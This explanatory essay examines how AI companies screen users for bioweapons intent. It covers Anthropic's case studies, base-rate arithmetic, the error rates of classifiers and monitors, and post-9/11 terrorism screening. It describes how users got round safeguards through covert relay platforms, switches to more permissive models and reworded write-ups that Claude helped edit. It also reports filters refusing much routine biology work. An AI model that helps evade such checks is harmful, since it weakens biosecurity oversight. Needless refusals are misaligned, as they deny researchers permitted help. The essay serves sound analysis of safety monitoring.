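Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the more careful kind of user. Its five biology cases all involve working scientists, and the company withheld their names, institutions and countries. It selected its case studies as the most notable and novel activity it had found, so they can't show what is typical.

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application seemed to come from civilian researchers, but the work would take place at a military research institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked all the related exchanges. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from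 countries where the company offers no service.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. The platform then began using more permissive models from other companies for biology requests that Claude would refuse. Claude also helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya research, which now described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of biological function. A text classifier would have been less likely to flag this wording, whatever the laboratory was doing.

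The second case came to light in the same month. A researcher had spent weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. The messages all went to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. According to the company, classifiers on its stronger models robustly block this kind of work, so the researcher could get help only from models that could do little beyond clerical work and helping with study design.

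In the third case, an account turned out to be a reseller's relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic traced the account's logins to proxies also used by a network of banned accounts. One customer had used Opus 5, a far more capable model, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifier didn't block it, because the research was dual-use and explicitly aimed to weaken the virus.

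The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them. The stated goal was to find painkillers and other drugs, but some of the molecules acted on targets linked to paralysis. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic banned both for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, so it did not have to decide what the research was for.

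The classifier let most of the venom and toxin work through, and Anthropic says this was intended. It built the classifier to keep novices from information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, while these researchers were experts studying new compounds. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone can't allow the beneficial uses of such research while preventing the harmful ones, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted access.

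Only the chikungunya case began with a block by the biology classifier. The classifier performed either very well or very badly in these five cases, depending on the scientists' intent, which Anthropic doesn't know. Counting the other four cases as misses would give a sensitivity of one in five, but only if all five scientists were seeking weapons, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. If the toxin researchers were developing medicines, the classifier was right to let them through, and if the chikungunya researchers were working on a vaccine, its one block may have been a false positive.

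Anthropic bases its suspicion on the users' institutions, the nature of their research and their efforts at concealment. Concealment is weaker evidence than it seems, because scientists in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve have to hide their location to use Claude at all, whatever they study. Vague progress reports may hide work on a weapon, but they may also protect unpublished results from competitors. The military institute is a better reason for concern, although armies also fund vaccines and treatments for their own soldiers.

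The CBS News headline *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* would lead many readers to picture a weapons programme, although the story includes the company's statement that it can't assert intent to harm.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found "roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science", and said some had notable dual-use potential. So 35 is not a count of weapons projects, or even of suspicious ones. It can't be used to estimate prevalence either, because Anthropic chose these institutions for their connections to particular governments and doesn't give the total number of users.

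These disclosures also concern different people from those in the attack records. Tin and colleagues' database excludes anyone under a state's direct control, while most of Anthropic's five cases have some link to state-supported research. Better data on terrorists and lone poisoners would therefore not help estimate how many government scientists use Claude, or vice versa.

### Why prevalence and sensitivity are so hard to separate

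Ground truth is the correct answer used to check a classifier's decision. People can check a classifier that recognises cats by looking at the photographs, but checking one that detects weapons-seekers requires knowing what each user intends. The company sees only what the user types and account details such as an email address or payment card. Anthropic says it cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use areas.

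The consequences are clearest in the formula for the flag rate, where p is prevalence, s is sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate:

flag rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

The company knows only the flag rate, which leaves one equation with three unknowns. If prevalence is tiny, the flag rate almost equals the false-positive rate, so the company can estimate the false-positive rate fairly well but learns almost nothing about prevalence or sensitivity.

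Even if reviewers could identify the weapons-seekers among flagged users without error, their count would equal the number of users multiplied by p × s, which isn't enough to determine p or s separately. If a company with a billion chatbot users found 500 weapons-seekers this way, it might have missed five others (a sensitivity of 99%) or 4,500 (a sensitivity of 10%). The Journal's "hundreds" are at best a count of this kind, since reviewers do make errors in practice.

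To separate the two, the company needs to learn of some weapons-seekers without relying on its classifier, for example through police investigations. In 2025 Indian authorities arrested a doctor on suspicion of planning to attack crowded places with a plant toxin. According to Inc., the Indian Express reported that officials had recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. If a court established his intent, OpenAI could check whether its classifier had flagged him at the time. Doing the same for many such people would give an estimate of sensitivity.

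Cases like this are scarce. Suppose a company learned of three convicted weapons-seekers among its users and found that its classifier had flagged all three. A classifier with a sensitivity of 37% would flag all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so the company could be 95% confident only that its classifier's sensitivity was above 37%. Even this assumes that the three were typical. People whom the police catch have probably been more careless than those they don't catch, and careless people would also be easier for a classifier to flag.

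A company can also have experts write dangerous requests and count how many the classifier flags. This precisely measures the classifier's sensitivity to those requests, but the result applies to real weapons-seekers only to the extent that the experts have correctly guessed how such people write. The test also does not measure how common weapons-seekers are.

### What a random sample can show

Random sampling avoids the classifier altogether. A company could pick n users at random, have experts study each one, and count the weapons-seekers.

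Suppose the experts find none. If the true prevalence is p, the chance that all n users are innocent is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on prevalence, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and the limit is:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a service with a billion users.

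| Users sampled, with no weapons-seekers found | Upper limit on prevalence | Most weapons-seekers there could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 10 |

A study of 10,000 users would be a large project, but if prevalence is around one in a million, it would have a 99% chance of finding no weapons-seekers. From that result, the company could conclude only that it had no more than 300,000 of them, which it surely believed before the study. To show that it had no more than 1,000, it would need to study three million users, which would cost $150 million at $50 per user.

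Finding a weapons-seeker in a sample doesn't help much in estimating how many there are. If a sample of one million contained exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the number on the whole service would run from about 25 to about 5,600.

Checking for misses is even harder. A company would have to sample about 300 million unflagged users to show that its classifier had missed no more than ten weapons-seekers.

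A company could learn much more by sampling only a group likely to include weapons-seekers than by sampling all users. Suppose that 1% of the billion users ask about advanced biology, and that all 1,000 weapons-seekers are among them. Prevalence in this group would be one in 10,000, and a sample of 30,000 would be enough to test whether it is higher. That would cost $1.5 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. The result wouldn't cover anyone who disguised their questions well enough to stay out of the group.

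However, every figure here depends on the experts recognising every weapons-seeker they review. If they recognise only one in ten, the upper limit is ten times higher. If some weapons-seekers write exactly as legitimate researchers do, no sample of conversations can put a limit on their number.

Experts will also suspect some innocent people, so a study that relies on them to measure the base rate has the base-rate problem too. Among 30,000 biology users there would be about three weapons-seekers. If the experts misjudged one innocent user in 100, they would also report about 300 innocent people. Their total would be almost the same if there were no weapons-seekers.

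## How biology classifiers perform in tests and on live traffic

The false-positive rate is easier to observe than prevalence or sensitivity, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published relevant figures. These figures mostly count pieces of text, such as one question and its answer, whereas the billion-user example counts people. Many also come from test sets with a far higher share of dangerous text than real traffic.

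### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution, about what Claude may help with. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the rules permit a recipe for mustard and forbid one for mustard gas. Claude writes many permitted and forbidden questions and answers, Anthropic varies their language and style, and the classifiers learn to tell the two kinds apart. A contractor also supplied a fixed set of harmless queries to teach the classifiers what not to flag.

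An early prototype refused too many harmless questions. Anthropic then tested an improved version on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from its free and Pro plans. Claude refused 0.38 percentage points more of them with the classifiers than without, or about 19 extra conversations, which was not a statistically significant difference. A sample of 5,000 is large enough to rule out a very high refusal rate but too small to measure a very low one. If a classifier flagged one conversation in 2,000, the sample would contain only two or three flags.

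*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, which is a cascade. Its first stage is a very simple classifier called a linear probe. As Claude writes each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score.

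Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues report that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier. This makes it practical for Anthropic to run a probe on every exchange.

To limit false alarms, the probe is trained with its score averaged over 16 tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger it. The training also heavily penalises a confident alarm at any point in a harmless answer, because in live use a single flag blocks everything that follows.

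If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It reads the question and answer together. The system then combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high. It is therefore acceptable for the probe to flag many harmless exchanges, because most of them will continue uninterrupted.

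Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, recording what the system would do without letting it act. Out of every million queries, the probe sent about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second stage, and the system flagged about 500 (0.05%). The second stage cleared about 99% of the queries it received.

Both generations of classifiers can be evaded, although the testers Anthropic paid to attack the 2026 system found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

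### What the 0.05% counts

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, gives a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues define that figure as the share of all queries that the system refused, and some of the refused queries presumably did ask for prohibited content. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the false-positive rate when queries are judged by their content. If nine in ten refusals were correct by that standard, the system would be wrongly refusing only about 0.005% of harmless queries.

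The false-positive rate is probably very close to 0.05% if every flagged query from a user who isn't seeking a weapon counts as a false positive. If weapons-seekers are anywhere near as rare as one user in a million, they would have to send a very disproportionate share of all queries to change that rate much.

The billion-user example also used a false-positive rate of 0.05%, but applied it once per user per week, whereas Anthropic's figure is per query. If every user sent ten queries a week and the errors were independent, the system would flag about five million innocent users a week instead of 500,000. With 99% sensitivity, about one flagged user in 5,000 would be a weapons-seeker, compared with one in 506.

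The errors probably fall unevenly across users. The 0.05% is an average over everyone who uses Claude, including programmers and people planning holidays, who would seldom trigger a weapons classifier. Suppose, as an extreme hypothetical, that 1% of queries concern biology and every flag falls on one of them. The system would then refuse 5% of biology queries. The true figure must be lower, because the classifiers also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a biologist could easily be refused many times more often than the average user.

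In its summary, Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation. The baseline for that comparison is the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025, which was a difference between two refusal rates and may have been due to chance. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a first-generation system on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries, which would make the drop about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final design took far less compute to run and did better against the hired attackers.

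Anthropic chose some of these rates, at least indirectly, by setting the threshold. For most of its comparisons, it ran each classifier on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and set the threshold so that the highest-scoring 0.1% of conversations were flagged. Two classifiers calibrated this way flag the same share of ordinary chat, so the better one is whichever stops more attacks.

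We therefore can't infer anything about accuracy from the 0.1% flag rate. A program that scored conversations at random could also be set to flag 0.1% of them, and it would catch about 0.1% of attacks.

Calibrating a classifier on one dataset doesn't guarantee the same flag rate elsewhere, so a company that wants to know its flag rate has to measure it on its own users. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their first-generation system and the first of their intermediate designs to a flag rate of 0.1% on WildChat. On production traffic, the first-generation system flagged 0.073% and the intermediate design 0.038%, nearly a twofold difference. Part of this difference may be due to the traffic, since the two systems guarded different versions of Claude.

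### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's first tier sorts text by subject and its second, a reasoning model, looks for dangerous content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives recall and precision for each:

| Tier | What it has to pick out | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Anything about biology | Text representing production traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
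| Reasoning monitor | Weapons help or practical dual-use help | Deliberately difficult biology cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The topical classifier's precision was measured on a realistic mix of text, so it should be a fair guide to live traffic. About one in four items it passes on has nothing to do with biology, but this matters little because it only means more text for the second tier to process. OpenAI had set a minimum recall of 95% for the topical classifier. The labels were synthetic, though, so the test measures agreement with an automated judgement of what counts as biology.

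The second tier's precision matters much more for finding dangerous requests, but it is also much harder to interpret. OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on attacks that an earlier version had missed and on borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled each case. In this test, about one in three of the monitor's flags was wrong, and it missed about one in six dangerous cases.

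In live traffic, the monitor would clear ordinary biology questions more easily than these borderline cases, which would raise its precision, but dangerous exchanges would also be much rarer, which would lower it. Suppose half the test cases were dangerous. The monitor's recall and precision would then imply that it flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. If it flagged only a hundredth of that share in ordinary biology traffic, or 0.46%, and one biology exchange in 10,000 were prohibited, its content precision would be about 1.8%.

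These assumptions are invented, and the real precision could be much higher. If the monitor's false-positive rate on ordinary biology were ten thousand times lower, precision would be about 65%, almost the same as in the test. Recall and precision on a hard test set can't show which estimate is closer to the real figure.

The monitor is also only one layer of protection. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent without the monitor, the model responded safely to 87.9% of prompts from attackers with doctorates in relevant fields. It responded safely to 96.9% of a filtered sample of borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic.

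If the layers failed independently, the two tiers would together catch about 80% of dangerous exchanges (0.960 × 0.838), and about 2.4% of the expert attackers' prompts would get past both the model and the monitor (0.121 × 0.196). The actual share getting past both could be higher, because a prompt that gets past one layer may well get past the next. It could also be lower, because OpenAI deliberately included attacks that had already got past an earlier monitor.

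These figures describe the monitor as it was in July 2025. The general approach to safety remained similar in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). By September, the system around GPT-6 Astra also included activation classifiers, which would change the whole system's error rate.

OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. Moving a threshold can't achieve both, so if the claim is right, the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. OpenAI measured this on conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It tested the model without the surrounding safeguards, so the results do not measure the monitor's errors.

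Astra is stricter with users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, so one false flag could lead to many more refusals for a biologist. This is another reason to expect mistaken refusals to affect the same people repeatedly.

### Errors on legitimate biology

Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even with all of them set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. Few people in a general collection of chats ask about laboratory work, so two classifiers can flag the same share of those chats but differ widely in how often they flag a microbiologist's harmless requests. In the final system, the second stage can override the probe, but the probe still contributes slightly more than half of the final score.

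Measuring such errors requires *hard negatives*, harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones. AI companies now compete to claim fewer needless refusals, but *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that no shared evidence supports these claims for scientific work. It tests 19 models on research prompts built from public databases of drug targets and of proteins linked to pathogens.

Another benchmark, BioTIER, from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, contains 398 high-risk or exploitable requests and 144 harmless ones, some of them safe questions about sensitive topics. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused every biology question would get a perfect score. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model called Beam came second of 13 on the high-risk or exploitable requests, with a score of 64.6%, and did slightly worse than the others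 on the harmless ones.

The largest errors on legitimate work appeared in a test of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with files and software. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), 14 experts wrote 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 tasks that conceal a hazard. In one routine task, the user requests small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom developer might. In one hazardous task, the user requests help producing a protein that seems unremarkable from the request, but an attached file shows that it is toxic.

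The team tested 16 combinations of model and software, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones, so a refusal in this test was weak evidence that the task was routine.

Most refusals came from the companies' filters, not the models. GPT-5.5 itself declined only 4% of the routine tasks, but OpenAI's filter blocked another 40% before the model could answer. Combinations of model and filter that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. This suggests that the combinations differ mainly in how readily they refuse biology tasks, much less in how well they distinguish safe tasks from dangerous ones.

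The test's design accounts for part of this result. The experts filled the routine tasks with words such as "pathogen" and hid the hazards in data files, where a filter that reads only the request would not find them. A real weapons-seeker might write more plainly. Wintermute and colleagues also say that their routine tasks are not perfectly safe, and that a cautious company might reasonably refuse some of them. The researchers work at LatchBio and American Wetware, and the agents ran on LatchBio's platform. A firm that hosts AI for biologists has a commercial reason to object to refusals, although that doesn't make its measurements wrong.

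LatchBio's follow-up, *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, tested six guard models, which are classifiers that anyone can download and place around a chatbot. The company ran them on 33 of the hazardous tasks and 40 of the routine ones, and pasted the data files into the text so the guards could read them.

Llama Guard 4, made by Meta, caught the most hazards, 25 of the 33 (76%), but it also refused 22 of the 40 routine tasks (55%). Because there were so few tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 59% to 87% for the share of hazards caught and about 40% to 69% for the share of routine tasks refused. At the other extreme, Nemotron caught 9% of hazards and accepted 88% of routine tasks.

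The guards often flagged tasks for odd reasons. Across repeated runs, Llama Guard 4 applied its category covering biological weapons 34 times to legitimate research, including work on an Ebola vaccine, and three times to actual hazards. It caught most hazards under a category for misuse of computer code, perhaps because the tasks contained scripts and sequence files. Five of the six guards refused a genetic engineering project meant to control malaria.

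Mistral's Shieldstral, which gives a continuous score, rated the routine tasks as more dangerous on average than the hazardous ones. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because any setting that catches more hazards also blocks more legitimate work.

Most of these guards look for harmful content in general, from hate speech to self-harm, so LatchBio was testing them outside their speciality. The results are therefore weak evidence about the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use, which the companies train specifically for biology and combine with other safeguards. But they do show that a developer who adds a free general-purpose guard to an open model should not expect the guard to screen biology well.

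OpenAI's own tests also contain some evidence of refusals on ordinary laboratory problems. For one test, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, introduced realistic mistakes, and asked what had gone wrong. Astra answered 48.4% of the 156 questions correctly, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment leaves out refused questions, as it does in another test on the same card, Astra refused about 24% of them. Not all of these refusals are errors by OpenAI's standards, because the company deliberately limits detailed troubleshooting in sensitive areas, but even an intended refusal would leave a virologist without help on a failed experiment.

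*BioGuard* (Tang, 2026) describes a screening tool that an independent researcher built at an Apart Research hackathon in April 2026. The tool reads a whole conversation and estimates how much usable weapons knowledge has built up. On synthetic conversations, it caught only 28.9% of the dangerous ones but flagged none of the harmless ones. When Tang used GPT-5.4 as the filter instead, it caught every dangerous conversation and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the harmless ones.

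BioGuard's perfect record on harmless conversations is limited evidence that its false-positive rate is low. By the rule of three, it would need to clear about 6,000 harmless conversations without an error to show that the rate was below 0.05%. Even then, the result would apply only to conversations like the synthetic ones in the test.

### Why precision in a test does not carry over

In Tang's test, 96.5% of the conversations GPT-5.4 flagged were dangerous. This precision, together with the model's error rates, implies that about 55% of all the test conversations were dangerous. If one conversation in 1,000 were dangerous, the same filter's precision would be about 2.2%. If one conversation in a million were dangerous, about one flag in 45,000 would be correct.

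Tests of related detectors have a similar mix. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of software meant to detect AI agents that have been tricked into working for an attacker. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share to see what would happen if attacks were rarer.

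In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. They allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts and measured how many harmful ones it caught. They did not use the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall, because it changes with the share of harmful cases in the test. OpenAI reports F1 scores for both tiers of its monitor.

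This makes monitors easier to compare, because neither recall nor the false-positive rate depends on prevalence. But a 10% false-positive rate is far too high for screening a billion people. It would flag 100 million innocent users, and even with perfect recall only about one flag in 100,000 would be correct. A monitor that does well at that rate may do badly when it can flag only one harmless case in 2,000, so the results can't show which monitor would be best for a large chatbot.

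Pramod and colleagues also recorded when each monitor raised its first flag, and counted the flag as correct only if it came after the agent had committed to something harmful and before the agent had finished the task. All the monitors did poorly when the harmful goal was spread over many requests, although several had scored well at the simpler job of judging whether the transcript was harmful. A biology monitor could have the same weakness. An ordinary test counts a flag on an innocent early question in a harmful conversation as a success, even though that flag gives a reviewer no grounds to act.

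Even with prevalence fixed, precision depends on which harmless cases the test includes. One of the detectors from Abbasi and colleagues ranked a random attack above a random harmless session about 88% of the time. At the threshold they set in training, it caught 77% of attacks but also flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of hard negatives.

If 2% of sessions were attacks, the detector's precision would be 11.7% if all the innocent sessions were ordinary ones, and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. With the benchmark's own mixture, in which 27% of the innocent sessions were hard negatives, precision would be 7.6%. Only the mix of innocent sessions changes between these three figures. Two biology classifiers could differ in the same way if one were tested on questions about cooking and the other on questions from virologists, even if neither classifier were better.

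The results for AlignmentCheck, a ready-made monitor running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, varied even more. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, it caught about 88% of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark and 87% on AgentDrift, but it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on the first and 31.3% on the second. The table applies Bayes' theorem to these results and two of the biology tests, keeping each detector's error rates fixed while the share of dangerous cases falls.

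| Detector and test | Dangerous cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Precision if half are dangerous | If 1 in 100 | If 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, tested by LatchBio | 76% | 55% | 58% | 1.4% | 0.014% |
| GPT-5.4 as a filter, tested by Tang | 100% | 4.5% | 96% | 18% | 0.22% |
| AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, tested by Abbasi and colleagues | 88% | 3.8% | 96% | 19% | 0.23% |
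| AlignmentCheck on AgentDrift, tested by Abbasi and colleagues | 87% | 31.3% | 74% | 2.7% | 0.028% |

The figures in the last two columns are too pessimistic for any service where most traffic is easier to clear than the test material. GPT-5.4, for example, would presumably flag less than 4.5% of questions about train times. The figures are more plausible for the second stage of a cascade, which receives only the cases the first stage flagged.

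A detector can also do well in a test for reasons unrelated to danger. Abbasi and colleagues trained one on the full text of AgentDrift's sessions, and it separated attacks from harmless sessions almost perfectly, but on AgentDojo it did barely better than chance. One of its strongest clues was the number 2026. Because of a quirk in the software that generated the sessions, that number appeared in about three-quarters of the ordinary harmless sessions in the training data and in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones.

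Synthetic conversations about biology could contain similar quirks, and both Anthropic's training data and Tang's test consist largely of synthetic text. Anthropic can at least check its classifiers against real traffic, where relying on such quirks might produce an unexpected flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

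Error rates can also change when users bring new subjects. Abbasi and colleagues built another detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions in familiar kinds of work. When they tested it on kinds of work left out of its training, that rate rose to about 5% for medical and coding tasks and 11% for web tasks. For banking and email, the detector missed more attacks instead, and the share it caught fell from 80% to 35% for banking and 62% for email.

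As researchers take up new organisms and techniques, a biology classifier could produce more false positives or become less sensitive. A company would quickly notice a rise in false positives, because its flag rate would jump and its customers would complain, but a fall in sensitivity would barely change the flag rate.

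## What terrorism screening programmes found

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and several European countries looked for terrorists by searching phone records, population registers and flight bookings, then investigated at least some of the people they picked out. The figures they published are incomplete, but they show what happened after people were flagged. Tests on text that researchers wrote or labelled can't show this, or settle how a detector performs when its targets are a handful of real people in a large population.

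### Leads from phone calls and emails

In 2001 the US National Security Agency (NSA) began a secret programme code-named Stellar Wind. According to GantNews, it collected data in bulk on Americans' calls and emails, without warrants from the court that normally oversees such surveillance. Tips from the programme went to the FBI, whose agents had to check whether they led to terrorists.

In 2004 the FBI examined a sample of these tips. It counted a tip as a significant contribution if it helped to identify a terrorist, deport a terrorism suspect or develop an informant. Techdirt's *NSA's Stellar Wind Program Was Almost Completely Useless* reports that 1.2% of the tips from 2001 to 2004, or about one in 83, met that standard. (GantNews extends the period to 2005, which seems inconsistent with a study done in 2004.) In 2006 the FBI reviewed all the leads from the warrantless wiretaps between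 August 2004 and January 2006 and found none of them useful.

The one-in-83 result, which would be excellent for a blind search of the whole country, came from a search that was at least partly targeted. The Offices of Inspector General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* explains that the wiretaps covered international communications in which the NSA had grounds to think one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. So at least some of the leads began with a person already under suspicion, and very few of those came to anything.

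The NSA also collected telephone records under section 215 of the Patriot Act. These records list who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. One order to a company such as AT&T or Verizon could cover more than 100 million people, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*. Analysts searched the records by starting from phone numbers they already suspected.

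The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism work, had access to classified briefings. The report also found no case in which the programme had directly helped discover an unknown plot, and it recommended ending the programme, according to Free Government Information, a site that tracks official documents.

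Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one. The NSA could now obtain only records within two hops of an approved starting number, according to a second report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, from 2020. The first hop covers everyone in contact with the suspect, and the second covers everyone in contact with them. The NSA still received 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, some of them duplicates. The 2018 records concerned more than 19 million different phone numbers, according to the board.

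The programme produced 15 intelligence reports. The FBI told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that only two contained information the FBI didn't have from other sources. One led the FBI to vet somebody and decide that no further action was needed, and the other, about a phone number that US authorities already knew, led to a foreign intelligence investigation (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 because of problems complying with the law.

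### Germany's search for sleepers

Some of the September 11 attackers had lived in Germany, and the police feared that the country contained more *sleepers*, terrorists who live ordinary lives until it is time to attack. The German police forces agreed on a profile of a man aged 18 to 40 who was a current or former student, Muslim, and born in or a citizen of a country on a list of mainly Muslim countries. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006) describes how the police used this profile.

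In the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, registration offices, universities and the national register of foreigners gave the police about 5.2 million records. Of these, 11,004 matched the profile, or about one in 476. All the states together sent about 32,000 records to the federal police, who compared them with other lists, including lists of licensed pilots and of people who needed security clearance under the Atomic Energy Act. The analysis took 18 months, according to *Bundesverfassungsgericht und Rasterfahndung*, a commentary by the civil-liberties group Humanistische Union. By the time of the ruling, more than four years after the search began, the search had not identified any sleepers.

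Germany may have had no sleepers to find, in which case any method would have failed. Or it may have had some who didn't fit the profile, or who fit it but seemed to investigators to be ordinary students. Nobody knew the prevalence or the sensitivity, so we can't tell from the result which explanation is right. Precision would have been poor in any case. If North Rhine-Westphalia had contained ten sleepers and the profile had matched all ten, only one match in 1,100 would have been correct.

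A Moroccan student at Duisburg University challenged the search and won. The court ruled that the police may search in this way only when facts point to a specific danger, such as an attack in preparation, and that the general threat of terrorism since 2001 was not enough. It objected that the people searched had done nothing to prompt the search. It also thought that a profile based on religion and origin risked stigmatising Muslims, and that indiscriminate searches could discourage people from exercising their rights. It did not object to the low yield as such, and said that a measure can be suitable even if it affects a great many people and produces useful intelligence about comparatively few.

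The ruling is also relevant to the problem that a large enough harm can make almost any action look worthwhile. The court accepted that the police may act on weaker evidence when the danger is graver, but held that they still need a sufficient probability of danger, however much is at stake. The ruling constrains the German state and doesn't determine which accounts a private company may close, but it shows that a legal system can take catastrophic harm seriously without letting it outweigh everything else.

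### Matching airline passengers

Airlines hold passenger name records (PNR), which include a traveller's name, route, luggage and means of payment. Under an EU directive, national units automatically compare the records of everyone flying into or out of the EU with police databases and with set criteria, such as an unusually long and expensive route. Staff must check every match by hand before anyone acts on it.

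At least five in six of the passengers matched by automated screening in 2018 and 2019 were found to be wrong matches when staff reviewed them individually, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) in case C-817/19. The court took this figure from a European Commission working document (2020), though the Commission's percentages give a slightly lower one for 2019. In 2018, automated screening matched 0.25% of passengers and staff confirmed 0.04%, so they discarded about 84% of matches. In 2019, the shares were 0.59% and 0.11%, so they discarded about 81%.

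Newer German figures are similar. In 2022 computers found 441,608 matches in 424.3 million records, and staff passed 87,845 of them to the border authorities, according to a Bundestag paper, so they discarded about 80%. By 2024 Germany was processing the data of about 90% of its air passengers, according to the German government's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*. That year it processed data on 153.7 million passengers, and police arrested 1,525 suspects, according to heise online's *BKA*. That is about one arrest per 101,000 passengers.

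A match that passes review does not confirm that the passenger is a terrorist. Many such matches only establish that the passenger is the person in the database, who may be wanted for drug offences or kidnapping. The EU figures also combine database matches, which find people the police already know, with criteria matches, which pick out strangers, as a classifier does. Criteria matches could be wrong far more often than five times in six, and the combined figure would not show it.

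| Programme | Searched | Flagged | Left after follow-up | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stellar Wind | Calls and emails, in bulk | Tips to the FBI | 1.2% of sampled tips made a significant contribution | FBI study, in Techdirt |
| Bulk phone records | Over 100 million people under one order | Contacts of suspected numbers | No unknown plot | Project On Government Oversight; Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board |
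| Two-hop phone records, 2015–2019 | Over 19 million numbers in 2018 | 15 intelligence reports | 2 with unique information, 1 investigation | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board |
| German sleeper search | 5.2 million records in one state | 11,004 in that state, about 32,000 nationally | 0 sleepers | Federal Constitutional Court |
| EU passengers, 2019 | All passengers with collected data | 0.59% | 0.11% passed to authorities | European Commission |
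| German passengers, 2022 | 424.3 million records | 441,608 | 87,845 passed to border authorities | Bundestag |

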